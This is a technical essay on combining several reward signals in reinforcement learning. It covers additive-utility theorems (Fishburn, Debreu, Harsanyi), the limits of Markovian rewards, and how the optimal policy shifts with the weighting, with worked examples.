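Suppose a designer thinks that kindness matters only if the outcome is equal, so that cooperating with an exploiter earns no credit. (Paying one reward only when another has been earned is known as gating.) Let mutual defection, which is equal but unkind, be worth half as much as mutual cooperation. Then k1 = 0.5, k2 = 0 and

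u = 0.5·u1 + 0.5·u1·u2.

The possible pairs are the same as before, so the rewards still have a product range. But the coin-flip test fails, with 0.5 for the first gamble and 0.25 for the second. No β can reproduce these utilities, because kindness adds nothing when the outcome is unequal, which would require a weight of zero, but adds 0.5 when the outcome is equal, which would require a positive weight.

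This designer is indifferent between the two unequal outcomes, whereas the ranking argument assumed that more kindness is always better. But the problem remains if the designer gives a little credit, say 0.1, for cooperating with an exploiter. The ranking of the four outcomes is then consistent with any β above one half, with rewards scaled from 0 to 1, yet the two values in the coin-flip test are unequal, at 0.5 and 0.3.

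Nor does it help if the two rewards vary independently in practice. Keeney shows that when the attributes are statistically independent, the expected utility still contains a product term, now the product of the two separate expected utilities. In the following table each reward is high half the time:

| How the rewards occur together | Kindness counts only between equals | Any weighted sum |
|---|---|---|
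| Always both high or both low | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Independently | 0.375 | 0.5 |
| Always one high and one low | 0.25 | 0.5 |

Correlation between the two rewards does not change the average of their weighted sum. It matters only when the designer's preferences include an interaction between the rewards, which the sum leaves out.

How much would the missing term change what the agent does? In a single round it need not change anything. With the conditional utility, the agent should cooperate with an opponent who cooperates more than a third of the time. A weighted sum with β = 0.75 on rewards scaled from 0 to 1 (about 0.83 in the study's units) gives the same rule. The reason shows up when the two are set side by side:

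| Own move, other's move | Kindness counts only between equals | Weighted sum, β = 0.75 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, cooperate | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Defect, cooperate | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cooperate, defect | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Defect, defect | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

The weighted sum equals the conditional utility plus a bonus of 0.25 whenever the opponent defects. If an agent cannot influence its opponent, its own move does not affect whether it receives the bonus, so the bonus does not change its choices.

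In a repeated game the agent can influence its opponent, so the bonus rewards it for provoking defection. Suppose an agent with a discount factor of 0.6 has just defected against Tit for Tat. Under the conditional utility, returning to cooperation is worth 0 this round and 1 in every later round, for a discounted total of 1.5. Continued defection is worth 1.25, so the agent should cooperate. Under the weighted sum, the totals are 1.75 for cooperation and 1.875 for defection, so the agent keeps defecting. The best move under the conditional utility differs from the best move under the weighted sum at every discount factor between one half and two thirds.

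Lowering the weight to β = 2/3 on the same scale would fix this, because the agent would then make the right choice against Tit for Tat at every discount factor. But it would also cooperate with unresponsive opponents who cooperate only a little over a quarter of the time, when the designer wanted it to cooperate only with those who do so more than a third of the time. No single β produces the right choice against both kinds of opponent. These calculations are new and are based on the study's game. Nobody appears to have trained agents on the conditional reward to see how often the difference arises.

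### Fishburn's theorem, and the job the grid does in it

In *Independence in Utility Theory with Whole Product Sets* (1965), Fishburn observed that most procedures for rating people or products on several criteria depend on independence, often implicitly, and that the field still lacked a satisfactory definition of it based on gambles. He defined independence as indifference between special pairs of gambles and proved that utility then takes the additive form. His 1970 book shows that when preferences have a utility function and the outcomes form a whole product set, utility is a sum of separate functions if and only if the person's preferences pass the coin-flip test, meaning the person is indifferent between any two 50–50 gambles that give each attribute the same separate probabilities.

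For two rewards the proof takes a few lines. Fix a base pair (x₀, y₀). The test says that a coin flip between (x, y) and (x₀, y₀) is as good as one between (x, y₀) and (x₀, y). Writing out the expected utilities and multiplying by 2 gives

u(x, y) + u(x₀, y₀) = u(x, y₀) + u(x₀, y),

or u(x, y) = u(x, y₀) + [u(x₀, y) − u(x₀, y₀)]. The first term on the right depends only on x and the bracket only on y, so utility is a sum.

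This proof uses the product range only once, to guarantee that all four pairs exist, because without them there would be no gambles to compare. Tennant and colleagues' observation is therefore one premise of the theorem, but they omit the other, that the designer is indifferent between the gambles.

Without a whole grid, the 50–50 test may not be enough. Suppose two attributes each have levels 1, 2 and 3, but only the pairs (1, 1), (1, 2), (2, 2), (2, 3), (3, 3) and (3, 1) can occur. No four of these pairs form the corners of a rectangle, so the test never applies and every utility function passes. But a sum would also require indifference between an equal chance of (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3) and an equal chance of (1, 2), (2, 3) and (3, 1), which nothing guarantees. For incomplete grids, Fishburn therefore requires indifference between all gambles with the same separate probabilities for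 each attribute, not only the 50–50 ones. *Decomposition of Utility Functions on Subsets of Product Sets* (1996) notes that the standard theorem for additive and multiplicative utilities also assumes a whole product set, and examines what still holds without that assumption.

The proof also shows how many coin-flip comparisons a designer has to make. The base pair can stay fixed, so a grid with m levels of one reward and n of the other needs (m−1)(n−1) comparisons. A 3×3 grid needs four, and equality and kindness need one. If the designer is indifferent in every comparison, the preferences also determine the ratio of the weights, because Fishburn shows that the separate utility functions can be rescaled only by a common factor.

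The 1976 textbook by Keeney and Howard Raiffa orders the conditions by strength. Additive independence implies mutual utility independence, which in turn implies preferential independence, the condition that the ranking of one reward's levels, when outcomes are known for sure, does not depend on the level of the other. Neither implication holds in reverse. Once a designer has established mutual utility independence, the formula with k1 and k2 applies, and one coin-flip question is then enough to determine whether the interaction term is zero, however many levels the rewards have.

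### Sums without gambles: Debreu's conditions

In *Topological methods in cardinal utility theory* (1960, reprinted in 1983), Gérard Debreu asked when a sum can represent preferences over outcomes that are certain. Such a sum only has to rank the outcomes correctly, but it has to do so at every level of every reward. Debreu used a result about curves in the plane. On a graph of two rewards, these curves are the vertical lines, the horizontal lines and the indifference curves, which join pairs that the person likes equally. If preferences are additive, one can stretch the two axes so that the indifference curves become parallel straight lines. Debreu's question was therefore when such a stretching exists.

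Wakker (1988), in *The Algebraic versus the Topological Approach to Additive Representations*, states the conditions more generally. Preferences must be complete and consistent, they must not jump when outcomes change slightly, and the levels of each reward must have no gaps. Wakker also defines coordinate independence, which means that if two outcomes share a level of some reward, changing that shared level does not reverse the preference between them. Adding this condition is enough when at least three rewards matter to the person, but not when there are only two.

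Fishburn gives an example with two attributes, x and y, and the utility x·y + x^y:

| | y = 1 | y = 3 | y = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x = 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| x = 2 | 4 | 14 | 42 |
| x = 3 | 6 | 36 | 258 |

The grid is complete, and more of either attribute is always better, so coordinate independence holds. But no sum gives this ranking, whatever score we choose for each level. The pairs (2, 1) and (1, 3) are equally good, so a sum would need score(x=2) + score(y=1) = score(x=1) + score(y=3). The pairs (1, 5) and (3, 1) are also equally good, so it would need score(x=1) + score(y=5) = score(x=3) + score(y=1). Adding the two equations and cancelling leaves score(x=2) + score(y=5) = score(x=3) + score(y=3). The pairs (2, 5) and (3, 3) would then have to be equally good, but their utilities are 42 and 36. So once each reward has three levels, a complete grid does not guarantee that a sum can correctly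 rank even outcomes without risk.

The requirement that this example breaks is the Thomsen condition: whenever the first two equalities hold, the third must hold too. It is what Wakker adds to coordinate independence for two rewards. (A stronger condition, triple cancellation, can replace both.)

Two rewards need the extra condition because coordinate independence is a weak requirement when there are only two. If one is fixed, only the other can vary, so coordinate independence requires only that the other's values are ranked the same way wherever the first is fixed. With three rewards, the trade-off between any two must also stay the same whatever the value of the third. For example, if a language model is rewarded for accuracy, for answering in the right language and for format, the amount of accuracy worth giving up for the right language must be the same whether the format is good or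 bad.

With three rewards, this requirement about trade-offs delivers the Thomsen condition. Suppose the table's two attributes had a third beside them, at level z. Find a better level, w, that exactly makes up for lowering x from 2 to 1, so that (2, 1, z) is as good as (1, 1, w). The third attribute now serves as a measuring rod:

- (2, 5, z) is as good as (1, 5, w), since the same exchange works when y is 5.
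- (1, 5, w) is as good as (3, 1, w), by the second equality in the table.
- (3, 1, w) is as good as (3, 3, z). The first equality makes (1, 3, z) as good as (2, 1, z), and so as good as (1, 1, w), which means that raising y from 1 to 3 makes up for the drop from w to z.

So (2, 5) must be as good as (3, 3). A suitable w might not exist for a large change in x. Debreu's proof, as Fishburn presents it, therefore begins with changes small enough for continuity to guarantee a suitable w, then pieces these small changes together.

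Debreu's theorem does not apply directly to equality and kindness, because each reward has only two levels, with a gap between them. Fishburn reports that no fixed number of such cancellation rules is enough for finite grids of every size. He advises deliberately looking for a violation and gaining confidence only from failing to find one.

A sum that ranks outcomes correctly when they are certain may still rank gambles incorrectly. Suppose two rewards can each be 1 or 2, and the designer's utility is their product. As Abdellaoui and Gonzales point out, the logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms, so an additive score can rank the certain outcomes correctly. In this example, the plain sum of the rewards does too. A coin flip between (2, 2) and (1, 1) has an expected utility of 2.5, and one between (2, 1) and (1, 2) has an expected utility of 2, but an agent that maximises the expected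 sum would treat the two coin flips as equal.

### When the range of utility rules out an interaction

There is one setting in which the range of possible values does help to justify a sum. Fishburn and Keeney (1975), in *Generalized Utility Independence and Some Implications*, consider utilities with no upper or lower limit. They show that, for the forms they derive, either preferences over some attribute reverse at some point or utility must be additive. Keeney's two-reward formula shows why. Writing a for u(x, y₀) and b for u(x₀, y), it rearranges to

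1 + k·u = (1 + k·a)·(1 + k·b).

An extra unit of b adds 1 + k·a to the total. If this factor were negative, more of the second reward would lower the total, and the same goes for 1 + k·b and the first reward. If neither factor is ever negative, their product, 1 + k·u, is never negative either. Utility then has a lower bound if k is positive and an upper bound if k is negative, so it can be unlimited in both directions only if k is zero.

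This argument requires mutual utility independence as well as an unlimited range, so it too depends on preferences. It also does not cover the earlier examples, because equality and kindness both lie between 0 and 1 and the heating agent's penalties cannot exceed zero.

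## Why a single reward signal forces a weighted sum

A designer can give a weighted sum as a single reward at every step. Two theorems, one from welfare economics and one from reinforcement learning, leave little room for a single reward to express other ways of combining two values, such as counting only the lower one. Neither theorem requires the rewards to be independent.

### Harsanyi's theorem

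The economist John Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, showed how a society's preferences must depend on those of its members if both meet certain conditions. The argument carries over to an agent with several rewards if each reward takes the place of a member and the designer's overall preferences take the place of the society's. It has three premises:

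- Each component has a utility, and a gamble's worth on that component is its expected utility. Here the utility is simply the amount of reward.
- The designer also judges gambles by expected utility.
- The designer is indifferent between any two gambles that are equally good on every component. Economists call this Pareto indifference.

It follows that the designer's utility is a weighted sum of the component utilities, plus a constant:

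U = c + w1·u1 + w2·u2.

An agent judges gambles by expected utility exactly when its preferences obey four axioms, stated by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. Completeness means that for any two gambles, either one is better or they are equally good. Transitivity rules out cycles of preference. Continuity means that if A is better than B and B is better than C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B. Independence means that mixing each of A and B with the same third gamble, in the same proportion, does not change which is better. Despite its name, this axiom places no condition on how two rewards relate to each other.

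The equality and kindness rewards illustrate the proof. The coin-flip test compared two gambles, one between mutual cooperation and exploiting a cooperator, and the other between being exploited and mutual defection. Both gambles have the same expected equality and kindness, so by Pareto indifference the designer must find them equally good. The utilities of any three outcomes therefore determine the fourth. If mutual cooperation is worth 1, being exploited 0.7 and exploiting 0.2, then mutual defection must be worth 1 + 0.2 − 0.7 = 0.5.

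It remains to find a constant and two weights that reproduce the first three utilities:

c + w1 + w2 = 1 (mutual cooperation),

c + 0.4·w1 + w2 = 0.7 (being exploited),

c + 0.4·w1 = 0.2 (exploiting).

The solution is w1 = w2 = 0.5 and c = 0. The same formula gives 0.5 for mutual defection, as Pareto indifference requires.

Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, prove the general case in the same way. They write a table with a column for each outcome, a row for each component and an extra row of ones for the constant. They then remove outcomes whose columns are combinations of the others, until no such columns remain. Some weighted sum of the rows must match the designer's utilities for the remaining outcomes. Each removed outcome corresponds to a pair of gambles that are equally good on every component, so by Pareto indifference its utility must fit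 the same sum. Peitler and Schlag note that Harsanyi's original proof contains a mistake, which is one reason so many later proofs exist.

The theorem does not show that interactions between rewards are unreasonable. A designer who thinks kindness counts only between equals fails the coin-flip test, and so rejects Pareto indifference, which the theorem assumes.

Pareto indifference is also stronger than additive independence, because it requires indifference whenever each reward's expected value matches, even if its probability distribution differs. A certain ½ of the first reward must then be as good as a coin flip between 0 and 1. A designer with the utility √r1 + r2 satisfies additive independence but would prefer the certain ½. To apply Harsanyi's theorem, this designer would have to use √r1 as the first component. With this stronger premise, the theorem does not need a product range.

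### What independence adds: unique weights

In Harsanyi's theorem, independence makes the weights unique, which is a different role from the one Tennant and colleagues give it. The relevant condition, Independent Prospects, is that for each component there is a pair of gambles that differ in expected utility on that component and on no other. *A Welfarist Version of Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem* (d'Aspremont and Mongin, 2008) explains that Harsanyi's proof used this condition implicitly, and that later authors showed the weighted sum does not depend on it.

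Suppose a heating agent has one penalty for the energy it uses and another for the energy bill, at a fixed price of 0.30 per kilowatt-hour. The bill penalty is always 0.3 times the energy penalty, so no gamble can change one without changing the other. The weighted sum is

β·r1 + (1−β)·0.3·r1 = (0.3 + 0.7β)·r1.

The factor in brackets is positive for every β from 0 to 1, so every β ranks the policies in the same order. A weighted sum exists, but the designer's preferences cannot determine its weights. If the rewards were exact opposites, with r2 = −r1, the sum would be (2β − 1)·r1, and the ranking would depend only on whether β is above or below one half.

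With three rewards, different sets of weights can give the same total even if no reward is a rescaling of another. For example, if the rewards are an agent's own payoff, its opponent's payoff and the sum of the two, weights of 1, 1 and 0 give the same total as weights of 0, 0 and 1.

If two rewards each vary, and any value of one can occur with any value of the other, they satisfy Independent Prospects, because one can change while the other stays fixed. The independence that Tennant and colleagues observed therefore guarantees that different values of β express different preferences about equality and kindness. Independent Prospects can also hold when some combinations are impossible. Suppose the only possible pairs are (0, 0), (½, 1) and (1, 0). Then (0, 0) and (1, 0) differ only in the first reward, while (½, 1) differs only in the second from a fair coin flip between those two pairs,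 which has expected rewards of (½, 0). With two rewards, uniqueness fails only if all the possible pairs lie on one straight line.

Even when the weights are unique, their values depend on the units chosen for each utility function. *Aggregation for potentially infinite populations without continuity or completeness* (2019) points out that one can absorb the weights into the utility functions and write Harsanyi's result as an unweighted sum. The theorem gives the form of the designer's utility but does not determine the sizes of the weights.

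### The same result for policies

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, proved a similar theorem for agents that act over time. A reward is Markovian if it depends only on the current state and action. If a single Markovian reward can rank all policies in exactly the order the designer wants, with the environment and discount factor unchanged, then some weighted sum of the original rewards can too.

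The proof starts with a count of how often a policy takes each action in each state, with later occasions discounted. The policy's value under any reward is the sum of these counts, each multiplied by the reward for that state and action. So V1, V2 and J, the value under the single reward, are all linear functions of these counts. If policies with the same V1 and V2 always have the same J, this linearity means J must be a weighted sum of V1 and V2, plus a constant.

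Harsanyi's theorem covers all gambles over a finite set of outcomes, but a learning agent may face infinitely many possible histories and can produce only the gambles that some policy yields. The theorem therefore does not settle this case by itself, and Skalse and Abate note that its conclusion can fail under such restrictions. The conclusion still holds for policies because an agent that takes every action some of the time can shift its counts slightly in any direction the environment allows.

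Pareto indifference returns in this proof as the assumption that policies with the same V1 and V2 have the same J. Skalse and Abate's definition of an objective doesn't state the assumption, but the result depends on it. Consider again the designer for whom kindness counts only between equals. With both rewards scaled from 0 to 1, this designer could pay the agent

0.5·equality + 0.5·equality·kindness

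in every round. This is a single Markovian reward, and it is not a weighted sum of equality and kindness. It doesn't contradict the theorem, because this designer cares how often the two rewards occur together, which V1 and V2 do not record. If the designer treats the product as a third reward, the theorem applies again, with weights of 0.5 on equality, 0 on kindness and 0.5 on the product.

A single reward forces a weighted sum only over the quantities whose averages the designer cares about, and the designer can add more quantities. Added quantities can capture interactions within a single step, but not interactions between totals over a whole run, such as the product of two returns, because a Markovian reward cannot depend on what the agent has already collected.

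The weights in both theorems can be negative. In *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, Pitis (2023) considers this desirable when combining several people's preferences, since one of them might be a sociopath whose preferences should count in reverse. An agent that seeks inequality also has a negative weight on the equality reward. To rule out negative weights, d'Aspremont and Mongin strengthen Pareto indifference to the Strong Pareto condition, which says that an option that is at least as good on every component and better on one must be better overall. Writing the weights as β and 1−β, with β between 0 and 1, already assumes that increasing either reward never makes an option worse.

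### Objectives that no single reward expresses

Skalse and Abate apply their theorem to four objectives. A Markovian reward can express each of them only in special cases:

| Objective | How it ranks policies | When a single reward suffices |
|---|---|---|
| Lexicographic | By V1, with V2 used only to break ties | Each reward either gives all policies the same value, or ranks them in the same or exactly the opposite order as the other |
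| Max-min | By the lower of V1 and V2 | The same reward has the lower value for every policy |
| Threshold | By how many rewards reach their targets | The choice of policy never affects whether a target is reached |
| Constrained | By V1 until it reaches a target, then by V2 | The rewards rank all policies alike, no policy exceeds the target, or every policy reaches it |

Outside these cases, each objective conflicts with a basic property of weighted sums. If two policies have equal totals, any random mixture of them has the same total. Max-min lacks this property. For policies with values (1, 0) and (0, 1), the smaller value is 0, but a coin flip between them has expected values of (½, ½), so its smaller value is ½. Peitler and Schlag use the same example against the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions, two standard solutions to bargaining problems. Both select (½, ½) over either extreme,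 so they rank the coin flip above both of its possible results, which the independence axiom rules out.

Constrained objectives also violate the independence axiom, as Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, show with a small example. The following numbers are invented but make the same point. Suppose V1 must be at least 0 and the designer then wants V2 to be as high as possible:

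| Option | V1 | V2 | Meets the constraint? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | Yes |
| B | −1 | 3 | No |
| Equal mixture of A and C | 0.5 | 0.5 | Yes |
| Equal mixture of B and C | 0 | 1.5 | Yes |

Here C has values (1, 0). The designer prefers A to B because B violates the constraint. When each is mixed with C, both mixtures meet the constraint, and the designer prefers the one containing B.

A weighted sum rises with every improvement in a reward that has a positive weight, whereas a threshold objective does not change when an improvement falls short of the target.

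A weighted sum cannot express the lexicographic objective, because that objective allows no rate of exchange between the two rewards. To break ties, the sum needs a positive weight on the second reward, but then a large gain in that reward can outweigh a small loss in the first. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) describes a safety rule of this kind, under which any gamble with some chance of a particular disaster, however small, is worse than every gamble with none. The rule violates the continuity axiom. If A is better than B and neither risks disaster, no mixture of A and disaster is exactly as good as B, because a mixture with any chance of disaster is worse than B, and one with no chance is just A, which is better. Melvin Hausner proved that preferences that obey the other three axioms still have an expected utility, but it may be a list of numbers compared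 in order of priority.

Skalse and Abate also give a more intuitive reason why a single reward is too limited. Suppose a max-min agent repeatedly chooses between an action that earns one unit of the first reward and an action that earns one unit of the second. If it has already collected three units of the first reward and one of the second, it should choose the second action. So its best choice depends on what it has already collected, whereas a Markovian reward always has a best policy that needs no memory.

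The agent could make the two expected totals equal without memory by choosing at random each time. But no choice of weights makes this the single best policy either. It earns an average of (w1 + w2)/2 per step, which is never more than the larger weight, so always choosing the action with the larger weight is at least as good.

### One best policy or a whole ranking

The theorem concerns the ranking of all policies. A designer who only wants one particular policy to be optimal has much more freedom in choosing the reward. In *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022), Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh point out that any policy with one fixed action for each state is optimal under a reward of +1 for that action and −1 for any other. Such a reward would make even the heating timer from the first section, which no β selects, the best policy.

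This method has little practical use, because the designer must already know which policy to reward. It also cannot express every task. Skalse and Abate show that any Markovian reward gives each state a fixed set of optimal actions, and a policy is optimal exactly when it always chooses from those sets. If always going left and always going right were both optimal, then going left in some states and right in others would be optimal too, so no Markovian reward expresses "always go in the same direction". A Markovian reward also cannot make playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability the only optimal policy.

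Skalse and Abate study whole rankings because training in a complex environment rarely finds the best policy, so the designer needs a reward that also ranks imperfect policies correctly. This is a good reason to care about more than the best policy, but it may not justify requiring the entire ranking to be correct. A reward that ranks only very poor policies incorrectly, ones a trained agent would never adopt, could fail the theorem's test and still work well for the designer.

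### Is one reward enough?

Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis holds that every goal amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single reward. *Reward is Enough* (Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton, 2021) went further, arguing that maximising reward could give rise to intelligence and all its associated abilities. *Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2021) replied that an agent needs a separate reward for each of its objectives. It quotes Silver and colleagues' claim that one reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives, different trade-offs over time, and attitudes to risk. Later theorems address each part of this claim.

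A single reward can represent a weighted combination. Vamplew and colleagues agree, but object that a linear weighting restricts the solutions an agent can find and cannot express a strict order of priority. Skalse and Abate's theorem supports their objection by showing that, if the designer cares only about V1 and V2, a Markovian reward can represent only weighted combinations of them.

Trade-offs over time cause trouble when the objectives have different discount factors. Pitis imagines an agent that chooses between work and play at each step. Playing earns 0.5 with a discount factor of 0.5, and working earns 0.3 with a discount factor of 0.9. Adding the two values gives:

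| Plan | Total value |
|---|---|
| Always play | 1.00 |
| Always work | 3.00 |
| Play once, then always work | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then always work | 3.18 |

The agent therefore plays today and plans to work from tomorrow. Tomorrow it faces the same choice and plays again, so it ends up following the worst plan in the table. To follow the best plan, it would have to remember that it had already played. Pitis proves that, in general, no Markovian reward on the original states can consistently combine objectives whose discount factors may differ. Adding information about the past to the state solves this problem and takes one extra parameter per objective.

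Attitudes to risk are similarly hard to express in a single reward. A cautious designer might prefer a policy that always earns 5 to one that earns 11 half the time and nothing otherwise, although the risky policy averages 5.5. Economists represent such caution by applying a function that flattens out as the total rises, such as a logarithm. Skalse and Abate studied whether a new Markovian reward could do this to the return of an old one. They prove that if the discount factor is at least 0.5 and the new reward ranks every conceivable history in the same order as the old one, the new return must equal the old return multiplied by a positive constant, plus another constant. The risky policy therefore still has the higher average. An exception is possible in an environment where many histories cannot occur, but the designer would have to know that environment in detail.

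These problems with time and risk disappear if the reward may depend on the whole history. Bowling and colleagues show that a single reward of this kind can represent any preferences over histories that satisfy the four axioms. They also prove that a Markovian reward can represent the preferences if and only if they satisfy a fifth axiom as well. Roughly, adding the same experience before two possible futures may only scale how strongly the agent prefers one to the other, by a factor that depends on that experience.

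Bowling and colleagues acknowledge that several rewards can express goals that one cannot, but point out that every such goal violates at least one of the axioms. The remaining dispute is whether a reasonable goal can do so. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) treats this as a limitation of rewards, because accepting the reward hypothesis means excluding goals that are incomparable or have no common measure. For example, someone who can't say whether justice or mercy matters more, and doesn't regard them as equal, violates completeness. Dropping completeness or continuity doesn't necessarily rule out addition. *Aggregation for potentially infinite populations without continuity or completeness* derives a sum of utilities without either axiom, although the utilities are no longer single numbers.

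Some of Vamplew and colleagues' arguments do not depend on the axioms. An agent that observes its rewards separately can learn about goals it isn't currently pursuing, so it can adapt almost immediately when its priorities change. This is a strong reason to keep the rewards separate during learning, but the agent could still use a weighted sum to choose its actions. They also argue that animals cannot combine pain and hunger into one signal, because animals must respond to pain immediately but can leave hunger for hours or days. This argument is less convincing, because a Markovian reward can vary with how hungry or injured the animal is if the state includes this information.

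The best case for violating an axiom is probably safety, where a designer may not want any amount of convenience to compensate for a greater risk of disaster. In an example from Shakerinava and colleagues, an agent that gives safety strict priority forgoes a high reward to take a safer route, and pursues reward only where the routes are equally safe. But exact ties in risk are rare when an agent has to estimate probabilities from experience, so a strictly lexicographic agent would seldom consider its second objective.

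## How the best policy changes with β, and which policies no β selects

A designer who accepts a weighted sum still has to choose β, and the agent's behaviour responds unevenly to that choice. Four policies with invented values show how:

| Policy | V1 | V2 | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 10 | 0 | 10β |
| Q | 7 | 6 | 6 + β |
| R | 4 | 7 | 7 − 3β |
| S | 0 | 10 | 10 − 10β |

None of the four policies dominates another, so all four are on the Pareto front. Each policy's weighted sum, plotted against β, is a straight line from V2 at β = 0 to V1 at β = 1, so its slope is V1 − V2. The best policy at each β is the one with the highest line there. The highest segments of the lines together form the upper envelope.

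The line for S is highest at first. It falls until it meets the line for Q, where 10 − 10β = 6 + β, at β = 4/11 or about 0.36. Q stays best until its line meets the line for P, where 6 + β = 10β, at β = 2/3. From there on P is best. R comes second at low weights but is never first:

| β | P | Q | R | S | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2 | 6.2 | 6.4 | 8 | S |
| 0.4 | 4 | 6.4 | 5.8 | 6 | Q |
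| 0.6 | 6 | 6.6 | 5.2 | 4 | Q |
| 0.8 | 8 | 6.8 | 4.6 | 2 | P |

Each breakpoint depends on how much of the second reward the agent loses for each unit of the first it gains. An agent with weight β should give up at most β/(1−β) units of the second reward for one unit of the first. Moving from S to Q gains 7 units of the first reward and loses 4 of the second, or 4/7 of a unit per unit gained, and β/(1−β) reaches 4/7 at β = 4/11. Moving from Q to P gains only 3 units and loses 6, or 2 per unit gained, so the agent should not move until β = 2/3. The weight of 0.625 at which the equality-and-kindness agent should start defecting against a constant defector is a breakpoint of the same kind.

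### What happens as β rises

The upper envelope is convex, meaning it never bends downwards. Consider the policy that is best halfway between two weights. Its total is a straight line in β, so its total there is the average of its totals at the two weights. The envelope is at least as high as this line at both weights, so its height halfway between them is at most the average of its heights at the two. For example, the best totals at β = 0.2 and β = 0.6 are 8 and 6.6, which average 7.3, while the best total at β = 0.4 is 6.4.

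The envelope is also piecewise linear, meaning it is made of straight segments. An agent with finitely many states and actions has finitely many deterministic policies, which always take the same action in the same state. For each weight, at least one of them is optimal. With ten states and three actions there are 59,049 such policies, each giving a line, and the envelope is the highest of these lines at each weight. *The Max-Min Formulation of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Park, Byeon and colleagues, 2024) proves both properties for any number of rewards.

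Behaviour therefore stays the same along each straight piece and jumps at the breakpoints. The jumps always go in the same direction, because V1 of the best policy never falls as β rises. Suppose A is a best policy at β and B is a best policy at a higher weight, β′. Let d1 be B's V1 minus A's, and let d2 be B's V2 minus A's. Since A is at least as good as B at β, and B is at least as good as A at β′,

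β·d1 + (1−β)·d2 ≤ 0,

β′·d1 + (1−β′)·d2 ≥ 0.

Multiply the first line by 1−β′ and the second by 1−β, then subtract the first from the second. The terms in d2 cancel, which leaves

(β′ − β)·d1 ≥ 0.

Since β′ is larger than β, d1 cannot be negative. Multiplying by β′ and β instead cancels the d1 terms and shows that d2 cannot be positive. So a higher weight on the first reward never lowers V1 or raises V2.

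The proof doesn't depend on whether the rewards are independent or correlated, but it assumes that the agent finds a best policy at each weight. If a designer trains agents at several weights and V1 falls somewhere as β rises, either the estimates of V1 are noisy or at least one agent has not finished learning. The result covers only the two rewards in the sum, so any other quantity the designer cares about could rise or fall.

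### Doubling a weight need not double the result

Hayes and colleagues give the example of a designer who wants to double the average output of a power system. Doubling the reward for power may not achieve this, because outcomes need not change in proportion to weights. With the four policies, the effect depends entirely on whether the change crosses a breakpoint. If we fix the weight on the second reward at 1 and call the other weight w, the breakpoints are at w = 4/7 and w = 2. Doubling w four times in a row then gives:

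| Change in w | V1 before | V1 after |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.4 to 0.8 | 0 | 7 |
| 0.8 to 1.6 | 7 | 7 |
| 1.6 to 3.2 | 7 | 10 |

Designers often tune weights by training an agent, looking at its behaviour and adjusting the reward until they find the behaviour acceptable. Hayes and colleagues call this process semi-blind, because the designer sees the results of only a few weights and may settle for a policy far from the best available. A designer who tried β = 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 here would get Q every time.

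A finer search would also find S and P, but never R. A designer who wanted V1 near 4 would see it jump from 0 to 7.

### Why no β selects R

R has a higher total than Q only if 7 − 3β > 6 + β, which requires β < 1/4. It has a higher total than S only if 7 − 3β > 10 − 10β, which requires β > 3/7. No β meets both conditions, so no β makes R the best policy.

Moving from S to R gains 4 units of the first reward and loses 3 of the second, a loss of 0.75 per unit gained. Moving from R to Q gains 3 more units and loses only 1, a loss of 0.33 per unit gained. Any β that makes R at least as good as S therefore makes Q better than R, so no β selects R. A weighted sum can make an intermediate policy the best one only if the loss per unit gained is higher after that policy than before it. This is true of Q, where the loss rises from 4/7 per unit for moving from S to Q to 2 per unit for moving past Q.

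A policy is supported if it maximises the weighted sum for some β. P, Q and S are supported, while R is on the Pareto front but is not supported. If we plot V2 against V1, R lies below the straight line from S to Q, in a dent in the front. A front with such dents is non-convex.

People can have good reasons to want a policy like R. In the mining example from Roijers and colleagues, the owner can send the equipment to a site with only the first mineral, a site with only the second, or a site with some of both but less in total. The third policy may be unsupported, yet the owner might prefer it because it partly satisfies two groups of clients.

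A convex coverage set is a set of supported policies that contains a best policy for every weight. Here it consists of P, Q and S. Someone who does not know the weights yet, such as a mine owner facing daily price changes, can compute the set once and pick from it each day.

There are infinitely many weights, so it is not obvious that a finite number of training runs can find such a set. Roijers and colleagues remarked in their survey that guaranteeing this with single-reward methods would be a nontrivial result. An algorithm called optimistic linear support now does it, and *SURF* (2026) describes it as a standard method for choosing which weights to solve. On the four policies it would work as follows:

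- Solve for β = 0 and β = 1, which gives S and P. Their lines cross at β = 0.5, where both totals are 5.
- Solve for β = 0.5. The answer is Q, with a total of 6.5. The line for Q crosses the other two at 4/11 and 2/3.
- Solve at both crossings. No policy does better there than the ones already found, so the search is over.

Only the weights where known lines cross need checking, because a new line that rose above the known ones anywhere between two solved weights would also be above them where they cross. Five runs are therefore enough to show that P, Q or S is best at every β, and none of those runs finds R.

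### Randomising can beat R

Suppose the agent may use chance. At the start of each run it picks Q with probability 4/7 and S otherwise, and it follows the chosen policy to the end. Its expected values are

V1 = (4/7)·7 + (3/7)·0 = 4,

V2 = (4/7)·6 + (3/7)·10 = 54/7, or about 7.71.

This mixture equals R on the first reward and beats it on the second. Any mixture that chooses Q with probability from 4/7 to 3/4 dominates R. Roijers and colleagues explain that mixtures of neighbouring supported policies can always dominate a policy in a dent. The policies have to be neighbours, because mixing S and P half and half gives (5, 5), which is worse than Q on both rewards.

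Grand-Clément (2026) proves in *Robust Markov Decision Processes* that a policy which randomises separately in each state can reach the same pairs of values as choosing randomly between Q and S at the start of a run. In each state, this policy chooses each action with probability proportional to 4/7 of the action's discounted count under Q plus 3/7 of its discounted count under S. Skalse and Abate's proof uses the same kind of counts.

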